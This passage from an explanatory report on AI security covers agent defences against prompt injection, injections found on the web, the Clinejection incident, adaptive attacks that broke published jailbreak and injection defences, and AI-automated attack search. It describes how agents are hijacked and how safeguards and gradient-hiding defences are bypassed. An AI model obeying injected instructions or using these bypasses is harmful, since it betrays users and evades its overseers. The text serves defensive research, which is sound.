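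The simplest limit is to withhold permissions. An assistant that can read mail but not send it can't forward anything to an attacker by email. But designers have to think of every route by which data could leave. In September 2026, Poireault reported in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that weaknesses in Salesforce's agents exposed customer records through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites. An attacker who owns a domain can see lookups of names within it, so an agent can leak data just by looking up a name in that domain that contains the data.

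Asking the user to approve each action is another common limit. It works for a few important decisions, but people who have to approve dozens of actions a day soon stop reading the requests.

A more flexible method is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied since the 1970s. Every piece of data carries labels, and anything made from several pieces inherits the strictest combination of their labels. An integrity label records whether the data came from a trusted source, so combining a trusted report with an untrusted web page gives an untrusted result. A confidentiality label can list who may read the data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

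A program then checks the labels against fixed rules before it runs any tool. The rules don't depend on the model's judgement, so an attacker can't make the program ignore them by manipulating the model.

### An email assistant, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise her three newest emails and send the summary to her manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains hidden instructions to send her private messages to an outside address.

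An ordinary agent fetches the emails, and the program adds their full text to the model's input, so the user's request and the attacker's instructions are in the same sequence. If the model follows the attacker's instructions, it outputs a request to send an email to the outside address. The program sends it because the assistant has permission to send email.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), a team at Microsoft, describe a safer design called Fides in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. It would handle the same request like this:

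1. The user's request and the developer's instructions count as trusted. The model's input contains nothing else, so the whole input is trusted.
2. The model requests the three newest emails. The mail tool labels their text untrusted. Fides stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the input stays trusted.
3. The model requests a summary of that variable. Fides gives the job to a second model, which has no access to tools, and stores its summary in another variable, also labelled untrusted.
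4. The model requests a message with the manager as the recipient and the second variable as the text.
5. The program checks the rule for sending messages. Only trusted text influenced the choice of tool and recipient, so the rule allows the message. The program replaces the variable's name with the summary and sends it.

The attacker's instructions reach only the second model. It may obey them, but it can do nothing except write text. The worst result is a false or empty summary. (Willison proposed this division between two models in 2023.)

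The main model can also request to read a variable directly. The model's input then becomes untrusted, and the program blocks any later action that requires trusted input.

The company may want to protect the emails' contents as well. It can enforce a confidentiality rule, so that the program sends the summary only if the manager is allowed to read all three emails. Without that rule, the program sends the summary to anyone the user names, on the assumption that she means to share it.

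Some requests are harder because the next step depends on what the emails contain. Suppose the user asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if any of the emails proposes one. The main model needs to know whether there is a proposal, but reading the emails would expose it to the attacker. Fides can force the second model to answer only "yes" or "no". Such an answer is very unlikely to carry an instruction, so the company can write a rule that lets the main model see it and still use the calendar. The second model then extracts the date and guests into a variable, which the main model passes to the calendar tool without reading it.

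An attacker can still put a false meeting in the calendar, but can't turn the request into a payment or an email.

### What the design guarantees

The guarantee has the same form as the ones for images:

for every text a from an untrusted source, the program runs no tool in a way that breaks the rules.

The statement places no limit on the length or content of a. It also doesn't refer to the model, so it holds however easily an attacker can mislead the model. The tradeoff is that the statement covers only actions that break the rules, so it protects the company only as well as the company's rules and labels describe what it cares about.

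An attacker can still change what the agent writes. A false summary that persuades a manager to make a payment breaks no rule, although the company could add a rule that the text of important messages must be trusted too.

Costa and colleagues show that the design can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning that the agent doesn't copy confidential data into a place where the attacker can read it. But an attacker who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, may still learn something from its behaviour. If an assistant contacts a clinic only when the inbox contains a test result, anyone who sees the contact can guess that a result has arrived. Preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything private, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

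The design also assumes that the user, the models and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. It therefore does not defend against jailbreaks, and its guarantee does not cover a model with a planted backdoor.

The guarantee also depends on the labels being correct. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might upgrade a document to "trusted" after it passes a filter for injected instructions. The guarantee would then be no more reliable than the filter.

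### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace. They paired each task with every attack in the same environment. Against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded. That number fell to 20 when the agent first discarded any tools it didn't need for the task. Fides allowed no attacks with its rules on and 21 with them off, because without the rules nothing stopped the model from reading untrusted text and continuing the task.

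The benchmark's scoring program counted three successes in that last test. The researchers checked such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the rules had blocked, actions that the rules allowed, and attacks that only changed the wording of a text. They had also labelled as untrusted every kind of data that the benchmark's attacks use. The result confirms that the rules work when the labels are right, but a company must choose its labels without knowing where attacks will come from.

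The rules also stopped every attack on the ordinary agent. Fides hides text in variables so that the agent can do more useful work under the same rules. The next table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed without an attack. The last column gives the percentage of tasks an agent can complete with the same sequence of steps whatever the untrusted data contains.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, rules | Fides, rules | Tasks with fixed steps |
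|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 95.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 90.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 57.1% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 74.6% |

Fides completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent under the same rules, but about 34 points fewer than the ordinary agent with no rules. Costa and colleagues report a much smaller loss of 6.3 points in their summary, for a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, with the rules switched off. This includes only the loss from hiding text in variables, which was 23.7 points with GPT-4o.

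Much of the loss therefore came from the model. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or read untrusted text that it didn't need. Both models date from 2024, and current ones would probably lose less.

A better model would not recover all of it. In many of the banking tasks, the user wants the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill, and the rules exist to prevent this. GPT-4o already completed 52.5 per cent of the banking tasks, close to the 56.2 per cent that have fixed steps. To complete many more, the company would have to relax its rules, as with the yes-or-no answer, or decide to trust certain files. A bank could reasonably trust an invoice that an employee has approved, but not one that has just arrived by email.

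### Prompt injection in use

In 2026, Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed 12,075 cases of injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The sites' own operators had placed 80.6 per cent of them. Another 17.6 per cent were in material supplied by others, such as job advertisements, and 1.8 per cent were in comments and similar user contributions.

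Many of these texts were meant as defenses rather than attacks. In a slightly larger collection of 15,387 cases, about 4,000 were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content, about 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and about 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. Most were copies of a few standard texts, and the most common was only a request for random numbers.

These instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8 per cent of the time when given the page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, which helps a model tell a hidden comment from the main text, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent. These figures are for crude, recycled instructions and would be a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could achieve.

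*AI threats in the wild*, published by Google in April 2026, reports a similar search. Google found mainly pranks, attempts to influence search results and requests to stay away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but with little skill. The number of malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gives no totals. Both searches looked for familiar phrases on public pages, so they would have missed unusual wording. Neither covered private email, where someone targeting a particular company would be more likely to strike.

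Criminals showed more interest in prompt injection as the year went on. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. By August, according to Cybersecurity Dive, sellers on underground forums were offering prompt injection tools for $150 a month. The existence of these websites and tools does not show that anyone has lost money.

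Researchers had little trouble breaking real products. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July, including Claude for Chrome, which works in a web browser. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks, kept prompt injection at the top of its list for language models that summer.

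One of those incidents, involving the popular AI coding tool Cline, shows how much damage is possible. Cline's developers used an agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit to their public code repository. According to *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the security company Snyk, a researcher disclosed on 9 February that an attacker could inject instructions through this agent and eventually publish a fake version of Cline. Eight days later, somebody published one, and for about eight hours every developer who updated the tool also got OpenClaw, an AI agent they had not asked for.

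The attacker had to mislead the model and also exploit weaknesses in how Cline's automated jobs shared stored files and how the project handled its credentials. An agent that reads reports from strangers will sometimes read hostile ones, but this one didn't need any route to the system that published new versions.

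## How security claims are tested

Companies protect their language models mainly with training, filters and monitoring, none of which has been proven secure. The evidence for such a defence is that people have tried to break it and failed. This evidence is strong if the attackers knew the system well and had plenty of time, but nearly worthless if they only ran a few old attacks.

### Attacking one's own defence

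Suppose the photo service's engineers add a step that rounds every colour value before the filter sees a picture, hoping to wipe out small changes. They run PGD against the new system and it finds nothing. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders at this point to switch sides and try as hard as they can to break their own work, because people who have spent months on a defence are easily convinced that it holds. Their advice comes down to four steps:

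1. State the threat model. Here the attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255, and knows both the weights and the rounding rule.
2. Work out why existing attacks fail against this defence, and redesign them so that they don't.
3. Check that the attacks behave as they should, for instance that stronger versions do better.
4. Publish the code and the trained model, and report accuracy on unaltered pictures as well.

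Security specialists call two kinds of attack adaptive, and a good test of a language model needs both. The attack may be designed for one particular defence, or the attacker may keep revising an attempt after seeing how the system responds. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind "defense-adaptive" and the second "iterative-adaptive".

The third step catches the common mistake of taking a broken attack for a working defence. An attack that is allowed to change the picture more should succeed more often, and one with no limit should always succeed. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, so if a filter still seems to do better than guessing, the attack is faulty. If doubling the number of search steps changes the result, the search had not finished.

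Testers also need to count successes photo by photo. Suppose one attack fools the filter on 40 of 100 photos, another fools it on 40, and 10 photos are in both groups. Either attack alone gives 60 per cent robust accuracy, but an attacker who tries both can fool the filter on 70 photos, so the correct figure is 30 per cent.

Publishing a defence's code saves other researchers a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues mention one team that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as attacking them. They estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones. They warn against treating their checklist as a certificate, since a useless defence could pass every item.

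### Defences that hide the gradient

A rounding step can make a weak defence look strong. For example, suppose a filter with a single input x blocks a picture if the score 5x − 2.2 is positive. At x = 0.5 the score is 0.3, so the filter blocks the picture. Now suppose the filter first rounds x to the nearest 0.1, and the attacker can change x by up to 0.12. A tiny change in x = 0.5 doesn't change the rounded value, so the score stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, which gives PGD no direction to follow, and PGD fails to find an attack.

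The attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. The slope is then 5, so lowering x lowers the score. At x = 0.38, the real system rounds x to 0.4 and computes a score of −0.2, so the picture passes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, turned this into a general method. Let g be the added step and f the original model. If g(x) is close to x, then

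gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x).

The attacker includes g in the forward pass and omits it only from the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps.

Some defences use rounding, which destroys the gradient. Others make the gradient random by transforming each input unpredictably, and attackers respond by averaging over many transformations, as they do for physical objects. A third group runs a long computation on each input, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow out of control. Attackers can respond by searching only among inputs that the computation leaves unchanged.

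Testers can look for signs of hidden gradients by comparing attacks. An attacker who can read the weights can do everything a query-only attacker can, so an attack that uses gradients should do at least as well as one that doesn't. If the query-only attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The same is true if one large step works better than many small ones, or if random guessing finds an altered picture that PGD missed.

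### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues tested all nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set for attackers. Accuracy fell to 0 per cent for four of the seven, although these figures exclude the adversarial training that designers had combined with some of the four. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the other two defences, kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and showed none of the warning signs of hidden gradients.

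Almost no researchers tested defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the defences they examined from leading conferences, even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks. Their attacks required no new techniques and were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

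Some defenders had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier defence. Others had set their search to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could have missed the errors. Most of the thirteen defences were no more robust than an undefended model. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team beforehand. One didn't reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

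The pattern repeated with language models. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) reports breaking all eight of the defences it examined. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), most of them with success rates above 90 per cent. Most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

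They used four general methods: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, search, and human red-teaming, in which people try to break a system with its owner's interests in mind. These are some of the results:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of the best reported automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it from the user's request | Above 95% |
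| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| PIGuard | Uses a second model to detect injections | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

On a standard set of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1 per cent for the first two defences and 2 per cent for MetaSecAlign. Against MELON, a search succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any information about the defence and 95 per cent of the time with details of its design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a little, but far too little to make the defence secure.

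More than 500 people took part in an online contest. On a selected set of cases, they collectively succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time. This compares hundreds of people with one program, but a popular product also has hundreds of people trying to break it.

These counts don't give the odds that the next defence will fail, because researchers choose what to attack and failed attacks are less likely to be published. The 2018 study is least affected by this bias, since it covered every defence at one conference that met its criteria. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive tests, although the method scales poorly to large models. Nasr and colleagues attribute the method's success to recomputing the attacks throughout training. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit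 Breakers were trained on attacks prepared in other ways, and all three failed.

### AI systems as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues (2020) wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because an expert had to study each defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could produce working attacks on published image defences, given the papers and code. One agent broke 75 per cent of a set of defences that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13 per cent of the originals, which had messy research code. The best agent on the originals broke 21 per cent.

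A year after those models of early 2025, *Claudini* (2026) reported that AI agents had invented attack algorithms that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing ones in its comparison. The agents received a library of known attacks, their past results, and a program that scored new attempts under a fixed limit on computation. They worked without human help, adding each new method to the library. Against an open safety model with 20 billion parameters, their attacks succeeded on up to 80 per cent of dangerous requests that the agents had not seen during development, compared with at most 50 per cent for the older algorithms. Some of the methods also worked against models that the agents had never used. The attacks require the model's weights, which a developer testing its own system has. *Claudini* proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum for any test of a defence.

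An automated attacker can also adapt during a conversation. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 ICML paper, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models attack agents in 21 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0 to 1 per cent of the time when only the first message counted, and 8.3 to 19.0 per cent of the time over 15 rounds, when the attacker could read earlier answers and change its approach. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a developer who tests with a single model will miss many attacks.

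Programs can now generate attacks by the thousand, but the attacks may all be much alike. He et al. ran two published attack programs against a small language model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a separate version of the model to resist each collection and tested both versions against three unfamiliar kinds of attack. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the version trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5 per cent of tests and the version trained on RL-Hammer's in 27.5 per cent.

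Their explanation is that a program that finds one working trick has little reason to look for another. Both programs get some reward for variety, but it is based on wording, so they can earn it by rephrasing the same trick. *PIPETTE* sorts attacks by how they mislead the agent and rewards new ones. Against agents trained this way, attackers who could revise an injection about 250 times succeeded in at most 10 per cent of tests.

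The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because there were only 40 test tasks and, as Zorz points out, the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the unprotected model. The larger collection did worse in three of four comparisons, but three of the four differences were only one or two tasks. The other was 19 tasks against 11 (47.5 against 27.5 per cent).

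Other work also suggests that large sets of attacks can lack variety. *SoK* (2026), a survey of known prompt injections, excluded one large public collection from its main count because near-copies would have dominated the results. Of the templates it did count, 77 per cent used only one or two classes of technique. *AutoPI* (2026) therefore reports how many techniques succeeded as well as the usual success rate. A developer who reports that an agent withstood 10,000 attacks should also state how many kinds of attack were tested.

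### Reading a success rate

If each attempt to break a system succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1 per cent, an attacker who makes k = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance.

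The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a reported success rate of 1 per cent does not show whether they are. Every target might give way once in a hundred attempts, or one target in a hundred might always give way and the rest never, in which case repeating an attack on the same target gains nothing. Figures that VentureBeat took from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, which Anthropic published with the model in February 2026, fall between these extremes. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been practically 100 per cent, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

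Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. If each of fifteen independent attempts had a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 14 per cent of the time. The rate in Jain and colleagues' test was 19.0 per cent, which suggests that the attackers learned from their failures.

An average failure rate also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the scenario. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 failed 8.3 per cent of tests overall but 60 per cent of tests on one scenario, where two competing models failed only 7 per cent.

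Whether agents' failures are related hardly matters to an attacker who plants an injection on a public web page. If 10,000 agents read the page and each has a 1 per cent chance of obeying the injection, the attacker can expect 100 successes either way.

An attack that never succeeds in a test may still succeed occasionally. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but an attack with a true success rate of 1.5 per cent would fail 200 independent times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of that size for the attack it used, and it provides little evidence about other attacks.

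The number of attempts an attacker can make depends on what they cost and who is watching. At 50 cents an attempt and a 1 per cent success rate, a success costs $50 on average, which is cheap if it opens a bank account and expensive if it produces a rude poem. Now suppose that the provider notices one failed attempt in ten and closes the account. On any attempt, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.01 and loses the account with probability 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is

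0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099) ≈ 9 per cent.

The attacker now needs about 11 accounts per success instead of one. This stops a casual attacker but not a company that can use thousands of fraudulent accounts, as the companies that copied Claude did. Detection also does nothing against an attacker who can develop the attack on a downloaded model and submit only the finished version.

### What developers report at release

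Large developers now publish some of these figures with each model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, states that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on every prompt injection test in the report, and that the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. It also states that, in agent tests without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

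Such reports let customers compare one version with the next. But the developer chooses the tests, and a comparison with last year's model on last year's attacks may show only that the new model has been trained to resist those attacks. Outside benchmarks help somewhat. Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan.

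In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, which brings in people with their own ideas. Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered one for jailbreaks of its safeguards. It mainly sought universal jailbreaks, which let a user work with the model as if the safeguards did not exist. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that over 1,000 hours of testing found none. According to SC Media, participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only for particular tasks, or roughly one for every 500 hours.

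The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief initial testing period, so one capable team can evidently learn something that a crowd did not. Another outside partner found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, whether or not they used one of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Given Nasr and colleagues' results, this is the least informative of the three tests, because the techniques were fixed and any developer could have trained a model to resist them.

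Testing continues after release, and people then disagree about the results. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic disputed one researcher's claim to have broken Fable 5. The company concluded that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Harm in free text is hard to judge, and in this case the company was assessing its own safeguards.

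### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection isn't named, but it fits the Act's description of adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err.

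The article sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no testing method. Technical standards are supposed to supply these details. A provider could satisfy the article's wording with a filter that stops known attacks, unless the standards or a regulator require testing against adaptive attacks.

For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, these duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Being powerful does not in itself make a general chatbot high-risk, but Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document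 adversarial testing. That requirement has applied since August 2025.

### Raising the cost or proving a limit

Anthropic thinks that preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It says it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale, and it keeps 30 days of traffic partly for this purpose. Most everyday security, such as door locks and bank fraud controls, also makes attacks harder without making them impossible.

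Nasr and colleagues hold defences to the standard of cryptography, where breaking a system should take more computation than any attacker has. By that standard, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no real security. They still recommend detectors as one layer among several, because detectors stop careless attackers.

The case for raising attackers' costs is strong when the attacker wants money, the provider can see the attempts, and one success does limited damage, but weak when a single success would be catastrophic or the attacker is a government with a large budget. The work required can also fall without warning. Participants in one bounty needed five hundred hours per jailbreak, an estimate that holds only until somebody finds a quicker way. Judging by the agents in *Claudini*, much of the skilled labour in that figure may soon cost very little.

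Insisting on guarantees rules out most useful systems, because nobody can prove, for example, that a chatbot will never give dangerous advice. A company can restrict an agent's actions by enforcing fixed rules in ordinary code, so it need not rely on a filter for those. It has only the filter to stop dangerous advice, and the most it can honestly publish is how long the best attackers have needed to get past it so far.

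## Why security research is separate from explaining mechanisms

Security researchers have mostly worked without mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a model arrives at its answers, and so far their guarantees don't depend on it. A company that can report only how long the best attackers needed to get a dangerous answer might hope interpretability will provide better evidence. If its engineers knew how the model arrives at such an answer, perhaps they could show that no wording of a request produces it.

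### Two teams and one filter

Suppose the photo service gives its filter to two teams. The security team wants to know whether anyone can get a prohibited picture through, while the interpretability team studies how the filter recognises such a picture, including which internal values respond to it and how later layers use them.

| | Security research | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
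| What researchers study | What the model does at its interface, under a stated threat model | Its internal representations and computations |
| What they claim | No permitted action lets the attacker win | This account describes how the behaviour arises |
| How they test the claim | Strong attackers try to break it, or a proof rules them out | They change internal values and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted |
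| Whether they assume an adversary | Always | Usually not |

The security team may also use the filter's internals. PGD uses the weights, and a verifier tracks ranges of values through every layer. But neither method requires knowing what any neuron responds to, and the result concerns only the output label.

Security guarantees and explanations of mechanisms differ most in which inputs they cover. A guarantee has to hold for every action the threat model permits, while researchers usually judge an explanation on a sample of inputs. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, uses such a sample for a small language task. The model is given a sentence such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to" and should continue with "Anna". The score Y measures how strongly the model favors the right name over the wrong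 one.

The proposed explanation is a circuit, a set of connections inside the network that may be enough to produce the behaviour. To test it, Elimadi leaves those connections alone and gives all the others the values they would have had with the two names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (Y with the circuit − Y corrupted) / (Y normal − Y corrupted),

where "corrupted" means that every connection has its swapped-name value. If Y is normally 4, falls to −4 when corrupted and reaches 3.2 with the circuit, then F is 7.2/8, or 90 per cent. Elimadi used 200 sentences built from two templates. A circuit that scores 90 per cent on them is a good account of how the model usually handles such sentences, but nobody can infer from it what the model will do with a sentence written to confuse it.

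People working towards a general theory of deep learning make a similar choice. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this work favours accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. Older learning theory offered guarantees for simple models, but those guarantees could not explain how well deep networks perform. A theory that is right about nearly all inputs succeeds by the standards of this science, but it may be useless for security because attackers look for the exceptions.

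The tests also give different kinds of evidence. An intervention that has the predicted effect directly supports the explanation. By contrast, Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because the defender has to show that no attack works.

### How the field draws the line

Carlini and colleagues distinguish three reasons to study robustness. The first is to stop a real attacker. The second is to find rare faults that random tests miss, even in a system that nobody may ever attack. The third is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. A model can beat people at a task and still drop to random guessing after small changes to its input. To Carlini and colleagues, this suggests that the model makes decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

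The last aim comes closest to explaining mechanisms, but measuring a gap doesn't reveal its cause. A team's aim also affects how it tests a system. A team protecting one spam filter with secret weights would run different experiments from a team looking for the worst failures of a self-driving car's vision system.

Rando and colleagues make a similar distinction, reserving small, precise problems for scientific understanding. They think the field has struggled both to build robust solutions and to fully understand why the vulnerabilities exist.

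The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues has no category for internal mechanisms. NIST's wider AI risk framework treats explainability and security as separate attributes.

None of this shows whether a good explanation would make a system more secure. Adversarial examples are the best case for studying this question, because researchers have spent more than a decade trying to explain them.

### Local linearity

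Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like linear models near any given input, so many tiny changes to the input add up. This explains why so many kinds of network are vulnerable and why a single gradient step is often enough to fool one.

Linearity does not explain why a network is sensitive to some directions and not to others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but look for the cause in how the network arranges the features it has learned.

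If a model is linear, the explanation gives a guarantee, because the owner can calculate the largest possible shift in the score and check whether it reaches the decision boundary. A deep network is only roughly linear, and the explanation puts no bound on how far it departs from linearity. That departure can matter a great deal. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained networks that resisted the one-step attack but not PGD.

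### Useful features that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature f as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after the attacker's worst permitted change:

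E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ,

with γ above zero. A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and fragile.

Suppose prohibited pictures happened to have a faint grain that made every second pixel brighter by 2/255, and harmless pictures had the opposite grain. A filter could separate the two perfectly by the grain alone, and it would learn to do so because ordinary training favours whatever lowers the average loss. People wouldn't notice the grain, and an attacker who could change each pixel by 8/255 could easily reverse it.

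To find out whether real data contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. Take a picture, say of a dog, and choose a class at random, say "cat".
2. Make a small adversarial change so that an ordinary classifier labels the picture "cat".
3. Put the picture in the new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a fresh network on these pictures and test it on unaltered ones with their correct labels.

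The fresh network reached good accuracy on ordinary pictures. It could not have learned to recognise cats from the visible content, which had almost no relation to the labels, so it must have learned from the adversarial changes. Those changes must contain patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats.

A stricter version gave all images in a class the same wrong label, so that every dog might become "frog". A network that relied on visible shapes would then get ordinary pictures wrong. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and each time the networks did better on ordinary pictures than such labels would suggest.

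This theory explains why attacks transfer between models, since networks trained on similar data will learn the same fragile features. It also suggests removing those features from the data as a defence. Ilyas and colleagues tried this by rebuilding each training picture to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network with some robustness. But when Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, robust accuracy at 8/255 was 2.0 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt pictures still contained fragile features.

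Fragile features are not the only cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, citing examples that Nakkiran built without using any. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. To identify them, they check whether an altered picture also changes the predictions of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random starting points. If those predictions hardly change, the attack has probably used a bug.

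Bugs are easy to disturb. Crawford and colleagues applied small random crops, rotations, flips and colour changes to altered pictures. Pictures from an ordinary PGD attack kept the attacker's label 95.1 per cent of the time, but those designed not to fool other networks kept it only 3.9 per cent of the time, and 85.7 per cent went back to the correct label. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, many of the successful attacks with very small changes used bugs, while those with larger changes mostly used fragile features. Adversarial training protected well against bugs, but the protection broke down once the attacker could change pixels by about 32/255, enough to alter the features themselves.

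### Superposition

The newest explanation comes from interpretability research. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, and researchers call this superposition. When the network reads feature j, it gets

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. The sum is interference from the other features. Most features are absent from any ordinary input, so the interference is small, and the network can remove it by subtracting a fixed amount.

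An attacker can make many small contributions arrive together. Suppose the photo filter has a "beach" feature that counts towards allowing a picture, and that it ignores any reading below 0.2. Twenty other features overlap with "beach" by 0.1 each. An ordinary picture with one of them at full strength adds 0.1, which the filter ignores. If an attacker can raise every feature by 0.15, the twenty together add

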